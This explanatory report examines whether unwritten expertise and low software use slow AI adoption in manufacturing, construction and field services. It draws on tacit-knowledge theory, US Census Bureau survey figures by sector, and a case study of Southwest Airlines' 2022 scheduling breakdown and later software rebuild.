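# Software penetration and unwritten expertise as limits on AI in manufacturing, construction and field services

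## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to read documents, answer customers, write software and settle routine cases. In most of that work, the material is already on a computer. But people in manufacturing, construction and field services (on-site inspection, installation, maintenance and repair) work on physical things, and many of them learned the job by doing it.

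One explanation of why AI spreads unevenly starts from that difference. AI takes over work fastest, on this view, where the work already runs through software and leaves records from which a model can learn. A paperwork-heavy business such as an airline has such records in bulk. A factory, a building site or a repair crew keeps much of its expertise in printouts, inspections and experience, and at the end of the job somebody still has to lift, cut, weld or tighten something. Physical industries therefore adopt AI more slowly. As an argument, this has four premises:

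1. An AI system needs inputs that a machine can read.
2. It needs examples or outcomes from which to learn a skill, and against which someone can check the result.
3. Software or a machine has to carry out whatever the system decides.
4. Manufacturing, construction and field services fall short on all three counts.

The conclusion is less precise than the premises because "adopting AI" can mean either that a firm uses it somewhere or that AI does work people used to do. Software can tell a mechanic which part to check without a robot, but replacing the mechanic would require one. A shortage of capable robots could therefore delay automation for decades while barely affecting the number of firms that use AI. Cost, firm size and management could also explain the differences in AI use that surveys find between sectors.

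### Software, paper and memory

In this report, software penetration means the share of an industry's work that people record, decide or carry out through software. No standard measure of it exists. One would be awkward to build, and a single percentage would hide important differences, because a business can use software for some of these activities and not others. Software may hold the temperatures in a refinery steady all day while two supervisors decide in conversation to shut a unit down for repair. A small builder may run payroll and invoices on a computer but keep no record of how the walls went up.

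Digitisation is a narrower term that means putting information into a form that software can read and search. A photograph of a handwritten inspection sheet is only partly digitised, because a computer can store and display the picture but cannot search the writing until a program converts it to text.

Codified knowledge is knowledge written down in manuals, drawings, rules or code. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that a person uses but has not written down, and may be unable to put into words. Whether knowledge is codified does not determine whether software can access it. A laminated chart on a workshop wall is codified but not digitised, and a company may have a year of digitised vibration readings from a compressor without anyone having codified what they mean.

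People who complain that a company's expertise is "all in someone's head" often conflate three situations that have different remedies. Some of the knowledge is on paper and can be scanned or typed in. Some could easily be put into words, but nobody has written it down. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr's explanation that a complete set of instructions for every technique would cost too much to write, so judgement, dexterity and experience always fill the gaps. The rest is skill that people can't put into words, however much time and money the company spends on asking.

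### Polanyi's argument and Autor's use of it

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this last kind of knowledge "tacit". *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) begins from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier essay *Tacit Knowing* (1962) makes the reasoning clearer with the example of a cyclist, who knows how to stay upright and keeps cycling, but may have no idea, or a quite mistaken idea, of how it happens.

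Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness from subsidiary awareness. A batsman has focal awareness of the ball, which he attends to. He has subsidiary awareness of the bat, his grip and his muscles, which he relies on and is aware of only through what they contribute to the stroke. If he switches his attention to the bat, he loses the stroke. Recognition works the same way. People know a face at a glance by features they cannot list, and a doctor who taps a patient's chest judges by touch and sound together. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless to them until they have practised at the bedside.

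An interviewer who asks an expert to name the cues is therefore asking about something the expert never attends to. Polanyi thought the cues could be discovered. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and he thought such studies were useful in training. But the cyclist had the skill before anyone studied it, and a list of movements does not give a beginner the ability to coordinate them.

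In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the economist Michael Piore describes how factories brought new equipment into use. The engineers who had designed a machine, or the vendor who had sold it, got it running with the plant's maintenance workers, then gradually handed it over to people with less formal training. Those people came to understand the machine in their own way and often altered it to make it easier to run, but they had great trouble explaining what they were doing. Piore links this to the "Horndal effect", named after a Swedish iron works where productivity rose about two percent a year for 15 years without additional capital investment.

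David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought Polanyi into the debate on automation in 2014 as "Polanyi's paradox". A conventional program executes explicit rules. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) gives the example of making a robot ride a bicycle. A programmer would have had to specify every step, branch and exception, and people who ride bicycles cannot supply them. Computers therefore took over bookkeeping but not work that depends on judgement. Autor lists doctors, architects, pilots and electricians among the people who exercise such judgement, so the paradox is not specific to the manual trades.

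Piore thinks Autor's conclusions are premature, though not necessarily wrong, and objects to the method behind them. Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask whether a machine could do each one. Piore argues that efficiency on the shop floor may depend on how the tasks fit together and on the setting in which people learned them, and a task list leaves out both. The same objection applies to the four premises above if they are applied one task at a time, because a system could pass a test of each task in a maintenance job and still do the whole job badly.

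### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Whether a machine could ever acquire tacit knowledge depends on why the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguishes three reasons in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what someone else needs to know. Suppose one of Piore's maintenance workers reroutes a pipe to make a valve easier to reach, and nobody marks the change on the drawing. The next engineer won't know about it, though one line of text would have been enough. Lynch notes in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that Collins finds this kind less interesting theoretically than the collective kind. For a company that wants to use AI, it may be the most rewarding of the three kinds because people can share it in conversation.

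Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. A fitter uses it when feeling through the spanner that a thread is about to strip. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its practices, and people pick it up by living or working with those who share it. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which takes a sense of what other road users expect. An industrial example is knowing how far a finished part can depart from the drawing before colleagues and customers would call it bad work. *Tacit knowledge management*, which draws on two years of action research and a partial trial at a large industrial plant in Brazil, treats quick and sound judgement as a core ability of people who have this kind of knowledge.

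The division matters because the kinds of tacit knowledge differ in whether they can be made explicit. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, and he counts building a machine that does the job as one way of doing so. He thinks collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", though a future scientific account of social life might change that. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi had argued that a home bread-making machine and its manual incorporated a master baker's tacit knowledge. Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this in *The bread-making machine* by baking with and without the machine. Collins later wrote that a machine can do much of what the baker does, but cannot judge how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable.

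Tsoukas, an organisation theorist, goes further and rejects the idea that tacit knowledge is waiting to be translated into explicit form, because Polanyi thought such knowledge essentially impossible to put into words. The disagreement is partly about who would use the explicit account. A written account of balance may be useless to someone learning to ride a bicycle but good enough for an engineer building a machine that balances.

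In practice, these kinds of unwritten knowledge occur together. A patent document, *Methods for tacit knowledge management and for transferring and developing tacit knowledge*, gives the example of a worker who can tell from the colour of the smoke leaving a plant's stack whether the process is running properly. The worker needs a trained eye, but may also need to know that the plant changed fuel that morning, which anyone could have mentioned, and what shade the people at this plant regard as normal.

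### Moravec's paradox

The physical step raises a separate puzzle. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines tend to be weak at things people find easy, such as seeing and moving about, and strong at things people find hard. One explanation is that natural selection had a very long time to refine movement and perception, so nearly everyone is good at them and people don't notice how difficult they are. Mathematics came late, and people vary widely in it. An essay published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, suggests that decades of exponential growth in computing power may have removed what once looked like part of the obstacle and left Polanyi's problem unsolved.

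Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, quantified these ideas by using language models to score about 19,000 tasks from the US government's occupational database on four features: how much people vary in performing the task, how much digital training data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task takes, and how far the brain's built-in efficiency exceeds that of neural networks. Maintenance, agriculture and construction had the lowest AI exposure, meaning the estimated share of a job that AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that now. The ranking is consistent with the claim about physical industries but supports it only weakly, because Schaal built scarce data and tacit knowledge into the score. Less predictably, tacit knowledge rose with wages. If well-paid office jobs also require a lot of it, unwritten skill alone cannot explain why building sites would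 lag behind airlines.

### From explaining to recording

Polanyi's argument applies differently to machine learning, because a model that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rule. Autor had treated tacit knowledge as the main barrier to computing, but in 2024 he wrote that AI is remarkably effective at acquiring it.

An experiment that Polanyi cited in 1962 shows why. The psychologist Ralph Hefferline and collaborators showed that a person can learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. The subject could not have described the twitch, but the experimenters detected it by recording the electrical currents in the muscle and amplifying them a million times. Whether a system can learn a skill therefore depends on whether someone has recorded it, rather than on whether anyone can explain it.

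In this report, digitised tacit knowledge means unwritten skill that has left recorded traces, such as decisions, outcomes, images or movements, from which a model can learn. Business writing often overlooks this possibility. *The knowledge your AI may never have* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, maintains that tacit knowledge by definition never reaches a database. Its example is a senior underwriter who senses a bad risk before looking at any data. The underwriter's reasons may well be unrecorded, but an insurer keeps the applications, the decisions and the claims that followed, and a model can learn from those.

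Language is the largest case of tacit knowledge. Collins lists its rules among the things people know collectively, and Piore says one could almost call language tacit knowledge. Language models still write fluently because people have left an enormous written record of its use. Collins would deny that these models know anything, since they do not share human social life, but a company can decide whether to install one without settling that question. Nobody has left a comparable record of how fitters judge a worn coupling. Methods for capturing such skill exist, but they have to create the record before a model can use it.

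For a model to learn an expert's judgement, a record must also contain the cues the expert responded to and either the expert's verdict or, better, what turned out to be true. The model can't learn how to reach a verdict without the cues, and if it has nothing else, it can at most flag what is unusual.

### A refund and a pump

Two invented cases show how the premises work together. In the first, a passenger asks an airline for a refund after a cancelled flight. The request arrives as a web form, and the booking, fare conditions, flight status and payment are all in databases. The airline has thousands of earlier decided claims, including some where the decision was reversed on appeal, so developers can train a system on some claims and test it on others. The refund itself is an instruction from one computer to another. Clerks who handle such claims also have tacit knowledge, such as when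 to bend a rule for a bereaved passenger, but whenever they do so, the file contains the facts of the case and what the clerk did.

A mechanic walks past a pump and hears that something is wrong. The pressure gauge reads normal, and the pump has no microphone or vibration sensor, so there is no recording of the noise for a machine to analyze. After listening to hundreds of pumps and opening many of them, the mechanic has learned which noise goes with a worn bearing and which with a loose mounting. A model would need those pairs of sound and cause, but they exist only in the mechanic's memory. The work order will record "bearing replaced" and leave out the noise. Someone also has to isolate the pump, drain it, open it and fit the part.

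The company could turn the diagnosis into digitised tacit knowledge by fitting a sensor, keeping the recordings and having mechanics note what they find inside each pump they open. This would take time because a well-kept pump seldom fails, so examples would accumulate slowly, whereas an airline receives refund claims every day. Someone would still have to do the repair by hand and decide whether to stop the pump now or let it run noisily until the weekend. That decision depends on how much disruption to production the plant can tolerate and how much risk people there consider acceptable, and a recording of the bearing contains neither piece of information.

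## How much do physical industries use AI today?

About a quarter of US businesses with employees told the Census Bureau in autumn 2026 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Construction and transportation are among the sectors that use it least, and manufacturing is in the lower half. Firms that use AI use it mostly for office work. The adoption figures count a firm as a user if it uses AI anywhere, so they include a factory whose sales staff draft emails with a chatbot even if nothing on the shop floor has changed.

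### The Census Bureau's survey

The main source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year, the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divides it into six panels, and contacts one panel of about 200,000 businesses every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Answering is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate for the winter of 2025–26 at around 10 percent, which still came to about 117,000 businesses.

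The Bureau reweights the answers by state, sector and size, so it can correct for small builders replying less often than small law firms, but not for differences between builders who fill in the online form and those who ignore it. If the builders who reply are more comfortable with computers, as seems likely, the published rates of AI use are somewhat too high, perhaps more so in trades where people work away from a desk.

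The result is an AI use rate, the share of businesses that report using AI as the survey defines it. Each firm counts equally, so a five-person roofing company counts as much as a car maker. The survey excludes farms and railroads. A company with sites in more than one sector counts towards the national rate but not towards any sector's rate, so a manufacturer that also runs its own shops is left out of the manufacturing rate. Leaving out such companies barely changes a sector's rate because there are few of them, but they tend to be large, so they would matter more if the rate were weighted by employment.

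The Bureau has also changed the question twice within a year. The software developer Simon Willison quotes all three wordings in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, points out that this wording left out businesses that used AI only for marketing or accounts. In November 2025, the Bureau widened the question to "any of its business functions". In October 2026, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that renamed the technology.

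The most recent national rates of AI use are in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, where the consultancy Kent Applied tracks the Bureau's results. For the survey that closed on 3 May 2026, Kent Applied and the Bureau both report 19.8 percent.

| What the Bureau asked about | Share of businesses answering yes | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | 4.6% in early 2024, 10% in September 2025 | Goldschlag |
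| AI in "any of its business functions" | 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 24.6% in early October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", in any business function | 24.2% in mid-October 2026, 25.0% by 1 November | Kent Applied |

Most of the jump between September and November 2025 must come from the wider question, since growth was much slower under both the old wording and the new one. The rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent is real growth, because the wording did not change during that period.

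The renaming seems to have made little difference to how many businesses say they use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share unsure whether they use it rose to 13.9 percent, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. For factories, the new list of examples may matter more than the name. The old list was machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. The new one includes computer vision for quality control, so a manufacturer with an inspection camera may now answer yes instead of no.

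### Which sectors lag, and what firms use AI for

In the survey that closed on 3 May 2026, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector (publishing, software, broadcasting and telecommunications) and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. For the physical industries, the ranking is better documented than the exact percentages. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national results from the previous winter, lists agriculture, transportation and construction as lagging sectors and puts manufacturing in the lower half. Goldschlag gives standard errors of one to three percentage points for sector rates, so sectors with similar rates could change places in the ranking, but the errors are far too small to explain the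 gap between the physical industries and the information sector.

The ranking fits the claim about physical industries, though two sectors fit less well. Around 14 percent of retail businesses used AI in May, well below the national rate, although a shop's tills and stock system record nearly everything it sells. Unwritten craft skill is hardly the obstacle there. In health care and social assistance, much of the work is hands-on and depends on the trained judgement that Polanyi described, yet 27.6 percent of businesses used AI in early October 2026, three points above the national rate.

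A breakdown within health care suggests why. Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Doctors' offices produce notes, referral letters and insurance claims all day, while care homes spend more of their time washing, feeding and lifting people. At present, AI use seems to be higher where there is more paperwork, particularly paperwork written in sentences, and an industry can have plenty of that alongside its physical work. A writing tool can do little with records such as till rolls.

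The transportation rate isn't very useful for the comparison with airlines because the sector also includes trucking firms and warehouses, and small trucking firms far outnumber airlines.

Construction lags in AI use, but the small size of its firms would not by itself put them far below the average. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 23.3 percent of businesses with one to four employees used AI, about the same as the 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. The rate was higher, at 40.7 percent, among businesses with 250 or more employees.

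Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Nationally, 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function during the winter of 2025–26, but those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The rate was between 50 and 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

A supplement to the same winter's questionnaire covered what firms used AI for. Among firms that used it, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common areas of use. Bonney and colleagues report that among firms whose workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, 85 percent used it for writing or editing, about half for finding information or technical help, and 47 percent for analysing documents.

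Production's low place on that list is weak evidence of how manufacturers use AI, because the percentages cover adopters in every sector and most of them are not manufacturers. Even if every factory that used AI used it on the production line, production would still rank well below marketing, which nearly every business does. But the figures make it a fair guess that a builder or small manufacturer who reports using AI is thinking of quotations, emails or a website.

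AI rarely takes over people's work, whether in offices or on building sites. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66 percent of users relied on AI only to help with tasks, and that AI had led to job cuts in 2 percent of firms. The NC Department of Commerce reports that about 10 percent of AI-using businesses nationally had used AI for a task that an employee used to do, and 16 percent had used it to replace older software or equipment.

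The physical industries may be catching up a little. Goldschlag found that in November 2025, manufacturers expected their rate of AI use to rise by five or six percentage points within six months, compared with about three points in finance and in professional services. Such forecasts have been fairly accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that around 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate matched that figure by the end of June.

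### In 2017, factories were among the leaders

Manufacturing once matched information services in AI use. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, used an earlier Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms to measure AI use in 2017. Fewer than 6 percent of firms used any AI. According to the MIT Sloan School of Management, the rate was about 12 percent in manufacturing, information services and health care, compared with 4 percent in construction and retail.

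In the winter of 2023–24, when the Bureau first published detailed results from its two-weekly survey, AI use ranged from 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture to 18.1 percent in information (Fortune, 2024). These rates cannot be compared directly with those from 2017 because the two surveys counted different things. That probably explains why construction's rate appears to have fallen by more than half. Comparing each sector's rank within its own survey is safer.

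The 2017 survey counted a firm as an AI user if it had any of five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles. Automated guided vehicles are driverless carts that carry materials around a plant or warehouse. Machine vision is software that interprets camera images, for instance to reject a badly printed label. Both are used in factories, but neither was among the examples that businesses saw in the two-weekly survey before October 2026. A plant manager who had used machine vision to sort parts for years might not have thought to report it after reading examples such as "virtual agents".

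After the public launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, any office could buy an AI tool that wrote and summarised text. Offices in information, finance and professional services had the most use for it, and they would have moved past manufacturing even if factories had kept adding cameras and carts at the old pace. The surveys can't separate this effect from the change in wording. Under either explanation, manufacturing's lower rank does not show that AI has failed in factories, because a large part of the AI the Bureau now counts works on language.

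A survey designed for factories supports this reading. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers about 28,500 manufacturing plants that were legally required to respond, so the results are unlikely to be skewed much by who chose to reply. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 22.8 percent of the plants reported some use of AI. The rate for all US businesses in the two-weekly survey did not reach that level until August 2026. The comparison is rough because one large company can own many plants, and the plants' rate was far lower once the researchers allowed for how intensively each plant used AI. Still, the survey suggests that AI use in factories is past its earliest stage.

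The plant survey also comes closest to testing directly whether a lack of software limits AI use, and its results don't fit the simplest version of that claim. Digitisation was already widespread in these plants, yet more than three quarters of them used no AI. Plants that did use it tended to have cloud computing and predictive analytics, which is software that forecasts what will happen. AI use was not associated with older on-site computer systems or with descriptive analytics, which summarises what has already happened. A plant can therefore have a lot of software but little of the kind that accompanies AI. These are correlations, and good management may explain them, since well-managed plants may buy every new tool earlier and plants with more structured production management did use AI more.

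Compared with electrification, AI has not been unusually slow to start in manufacturing. Goldschlag notes that electricity supplied 9 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1909 and 53 percent in 1929. By 2021, 22.8 percent of plants had some AI.

### Why other surveys find much more AI

Other estimates of AI adoption are much higher than the Census Bureau's. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. A Federal Reserve comparison, summarised by the technology news site TechInformed, set the Bureau's 18 percent of firms beside two other American estimates for late 2025. One found that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and the other that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted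 AI.

Part of the gap arises because one rate counts firms equally and the other weights them by employment. Suppose a town has one manufacturer with 1,000 employees, which uses AI, and nine workshops with ten employees each, which don't. Only 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 92 percent of the employees work for a firm that does. Weighting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Bureau's own employment-weighted rate that winter was 32 percent, less than half of 78.

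The rest must come from the questions and the people who answer them. The Bureau asks about the last two weeks, so a firm that tried a chatbot in spring and dropped it should answer no. Surveys also differ in whether they count trivial use. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's list of causes includes differences in what respondents know and their wish to give an answer that sounds good. A manager may not know what staff do with a chatbot, and an executive may not want to tell an economist that the company has done nothing about AI.

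The high figures also reflect fairly light use, so a firm can be among the 69 percent and run almost exactly as it did before. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly themselves, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

Adoption can also be measured by payments, which are firmer evidence than survey answers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. That estimate appears to rest on data from Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software. Firms that manage expenses through such a service already run more of their business on software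 than a builder who keeps paper receipts, so the estimate may not represent builders like that, whose use of AI is in question here.

British construction businesses report much more AI use than American ones. The Federation of Master Builders and the Chartered Institute of Building surveyed construction businesses for the first half of 2026. Designing Buildings' *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026) reports that 57 percent were using AI more than a year earlier and 22 percent were not using it at all. Up to 78 percent were therefore using it to some extent, whereas construction ranks near the bottom of US industries for AI use. British builders are probably not that far ahead. Businesses that answer a professional body's survey are probably better organised than the average small builder. The surveys also ask different questions, and a business that uses AI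 only occasionally could truthfully tell the US survey that it had not used AI in the last two weeks, but could not tell the British one that it did not use AI at all. The 57 percent figure measures change rather than the level of use, so it would include a builder who went from one AI-written letter a year to one a month.

None of these higher estimates overturns the ranking of sectors. Comparing construction with banking requires asking both the same question, and any gap between a builders' survey and a general one would mostly reflect differences in the questionnaires.

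### Exposure compared with use

Unlike use rates, which show what firms do now, exposure scores estimate what AI could do in each occupation. Schaal's index ranked construction and maintenance among the least exposed, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) got a similar result with a different method. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. TechInformed reports that the BLS combined five outside sources. Three compare AI's capabilities with the tasks or abilities each occupation involves, and two track how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

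The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) reports in *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026) that 45 of 47 construction-related occupations had low or moderate exposure to AI, and none had very high exposure. Carpenters, roofers, labourers and equipment operators all scored low. Only construction managers and building inspectors had high exposure, which NAHB attributes to the planning, documents and scheduling in those jobs.

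Construction has both low exposure to AI and low use of it, but these are not independent pieces of evidence, because the BLS exposure measure already includes data on Claude and Copilot use. Those data also don't cover much of the AI in factories, such as cameras that reject faulty parts. The official categories could therefore understate exposure in production jobs for the same reason that the old survey wording could understate use.

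An occupation's exposure to AI is also a poor guide to whether the firms employing those workers will appear in the surveys as AI users. Roofers have low exposure, but a roofing firm still sends estimates and chases unpaid bills, and NAHB finds that builders use AI mainly for such information-heavy tasks. If the owner writes the estimates with a chatbot, the firm counts as an AI user even though the roofers' work hasn't changed.

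Building inspectors are harder to reconcile with the claim that unwritten expertise holds AI back in work such as inspection. An inspector checks plans against rules, walks round the site and writes a report. Language models are well suited to reading the plans and drafting the report, and those tasks may be enough to put the whole occupation in the high category. The score doesn't separately measure the site walk, during which the inspector decides whether a crack in a foundation is harmless.

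## Are airlines easier to automate than factories and building sites?

Only some airline work is easier to automate than work in factories and on building sites. Airlines already sell seats, plan flights and deal with disruption almost entirely through software, and an AI system could take over that work far more readily than bricklaying. But most airline employees fly, load or repair aircraft, or look after passengers on board. Office jobs make up a smaller share of the workforce at US airlines than at US building contractors.

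### One cancelled flight

The refund in the earlier example came at the end of a longer chain of decisions. Suppose snow slows the airport at Denver and an airline cancels an evening flight to Nashville. Details vary between airlines, but the chain usually looks something like this:

1. Controllers in the operations centre choose which flight to cancel. Their software lists how many passengers each flight carries, how many of them have connections, and where each aircraft has to be the next morning.
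2. The aircraft should have left Nashville at six the next morning, so that flight now needs a different one. Optimisation software searches for a swap that disrupts few other flights and still gets every aircraft to its next maintenance check on time.
3. The crew is in the wrong city for its next flight. Crew-scheduling software looks for replacements who are nearby, qualified on that type of aircraft and within the legal limits on working hours.
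4. The reservation system moves passengers to other flights and sends them messages. A passenger who no longer wants to travel asks for a refund.
5. Software gives the gate to another flight, while ground staff take the bags out of the hold.
6. The airline records the cancellation and its cause for the US Department of Transportation, which publishes figures on airlines' punctuality.

Apart from unloading the bags, every step starts from data and ends in an instruction to another program or a message to somebody's phone. The airline also learns quickly whether a decision worked, because it sees whether the replacement flight leaves. These conditions are close to ideal for an AI agent, a program built on a language model that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps. Pricing has the same features, since the airline sets a fare in software and sees within hours how many people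 buy.

However, conventional software already does the hardest calculations in the chain. A crew-scheduling program searches through possible assignments under rules that programmers have written down. An agent would add more between programs, where a person now reads one screen and types into another. Ghaleb Rostom of Amadeus, which sells reservation software to airlines, told the travel technology news site PhocusWire that agents could connect departments that work in silos. One agent might spot a route that sells badly, and another might draft an advertising campaign for it.

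Those gaps are a reason to be cautious about the phrase "runs through software". An airline can have every relevant fact in some database and still have no single place where an agent could look up the state of the business. Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® runs end-to-end on Agentforce Service* (2026) describes a project to combine booking, loyalty, flight and account data so that employees spend less time searching. Salesforce sells the system, so it has reason to praise it, but the project would have had little point if the data had already been in one place.

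### Southwest in December 2022

The failure of Southwest Airlines' software in December 2022 shows how much an airline depends on it. Winter Storm Elliott hit most US airlines just before Christmas. Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights between 21 and 31 December and disrupted the journeys of more than two million customers, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown*.

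The storm started the disruption, and the airline's outdated crew-scheduling software was one reason it lasted so long, as PhocusWire notes. Each cancellation left pilots and flight attendants away from where the schedule had placed them. As cancellations accumulated, the software's record of crew locations became out of date. Schedulers tried to find crews by telephone and match them to aircraft by hand, but they could not keep up with the changes to the schedule.

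Southwest had aircraft and qualified crews but could not match them without working software. A builder whose office computers fail can usually keep pouring concrete that day. The breakdown therefore supports the view that airlines have high software penetration. It also shows a weakness that an AI agent would share, since an agent relying on the crew database that week would have sent instructions to people who weren't where the database listed them.

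In December 2023 the Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for slow or improper refunds, late notification of flight changes and inadequate customer service. Travel Weekly reports that the penalty was 30 times larger than any the department had previously imposed for consumer protection. All three failures belong to the fourth step above. These tasks look easiest to automate, but Southwest failed at them when the volume rose, even though it had plenty of software.

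Two years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million that Southwest owed the Treasury, because the airline had spent $112.4 million on its operations control centre. The money paid for software to assign gates and plan flights, a new system for tracking aircraft movements, and optimisers that work out how to get aircraft and crews back into position. Southwest had invested more than $1 billion across the whole company since the breakdown.

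In 2022 Southwest ranked sixth for punctuality among the ten largest US airlines and eighth for the share of flights it completed. It rose to third on both measures in the first nine months of 2025. The department attributes the improvement to the investments. That is plausible, but the department was also using the improvement to justify the waiver, and a ranking depends partly on how rivals perform. The order does not mention AI, and as far as it shows, Southwest made these gains by replacing old software with better conventional software.

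### Rebuilding the software with AI

Southwest's use of AI here is mostly for programming. The airline is developing a replacement for the crew-scheduling software, and PhocusWire reports that it uses AI agents to write and test the new software faster. The tool is Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon. In a joint announcement with Southwest, Amazon (2026) said more than 2,700 Southwest developers were using Kiro. They were also using it to rework the old code behind the airline's website, with engineers still responsible for checking the results.

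The announcement says that some tasks now take minutes instead of hours, but it gives no before-and-after figures for a whole project. It also shows how old an airline's technology can be. In June 2026 Southwest still ran most of its systems on its own premises, and it plans to finish moving them to Amazon's data centres in 2028, more than five years after the breakdown.

Reliance on unwritten expertise can also be a problem in airline software. PwC's *Southwest Airlines*, a case study of the consultancy's own work, describes the system that manages crew attendance and leave. Marty Garza, a Southwest vice president, says the system had become hard to maintain because it lacked accurate documentation and the airline relied too much on "tacit knowledge". People usually make this complaint about factories and repair crews.

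PwC used generative AI to read the program's source code and turn it into written requirements for a replacement. Southwest's specialists reviewed the results in workshops and accepted 90 percent of the requirements, which came to more than 600. Preparing the list took five weeks, compared with an estimated ten using traditional methods. The saving is uncertain because the ten weeks is an estimate and a consultancy is likely to publish its successes.

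Still, the project shows an advantage that airlines have over the mechanic with the noisy pump. Employees may have forgotten why the leave system treats some absences differently, but the rule is still in the code, because the program could not apply it otherwise. But the reasons for a rule may be lost for good, which is presumably partly why the specialists had to sit in the workshops.

### Who works for an airline?

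The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes detailed counts of jobs by occupation for scheduled airlines and for contractors that put up non-residential buildings such as offices, schools and factories. In May 2023 the two workforces divided roughly as follows.

| Kind of work | Share of jobs at airlines | Share of jobs at building contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Office, management, sales and professional | 29% | 41% |
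| Pilots and cabin crew | 43% | almost none |
| Building trades and their supervisors | almost none | 52% |
| Moving bags, cargo and materials | 16% | 1% |
| Maintenance and repair | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 5% | 3% |

Builders of homes have about 40 percent of their staff in the office group, so the result doesn't depend on picking large commercial contractors.

The contrast is sharper in wages than in headcount. Multiplying each occupation group's headcount by its average pay gives the office group about 18 percent of the airlines' wage bill and about 52 percent of the contractors'. Pilots hold 18 percent of airline jobs but earn about 46 percent of airline wages. If AI spread according to how much a business spends on office work, building contractors would be well ahead of airlines.

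The groups are rough. Construction managers count as office staff here, though many spend much of the week on site. Half of the airline office group are reservation and ticket agents, many of whom work at check-in desks or gates and handle passengers and bags as well as bookings.

The figures also leave people out. They count about 1,030 software developers across all US scheduled airlines, but Southwest alone says more than 2,700 developers use its coding tool. This is probably because the Bureau classifies each workplace by what happens there, so separate head offices and outside software firms fall into other industries. Airlines therefore have more office staff than the table suggests. But to match the contractors' share, they would need about 100,000 more than the roughly 137,000 in the table, even if contractors had no uncounted head offices of their own.

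Outside firms do much of the physical work for both general contractors and airlines. A general contractor typically hires specialist companies for the wiring, plumbing and roofing, and their workers don't appear in its employment figures. Airlines do the same with maintenance and ground handling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 39,660 aircraft mechanics at aviation support companies in May 2022, and about 26,000 employed directly by scheduled airlines a year later. Counting only direct employees therefore greatly understates the share of physical work in a building project and somewhat understates it in a flight.

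Airlines stand out because they make the same few kinds of decision many times and record each one in a standard form. Southwest carried more than 134 million customers in 2025 with about 73,000 employees, or about 1,800 customers per employee, and every journey began with a booking. Once developers have built a system that can handle a missed connection, it can handle millions more. A contractor's estimator also works at a computer all day, but prices a building that nobody has built before, on ground that nobody has fully surveyed. "Paperwork-heavy" is useful in this comparison only if it means having many similar cases in standard records, rather than many clerks.

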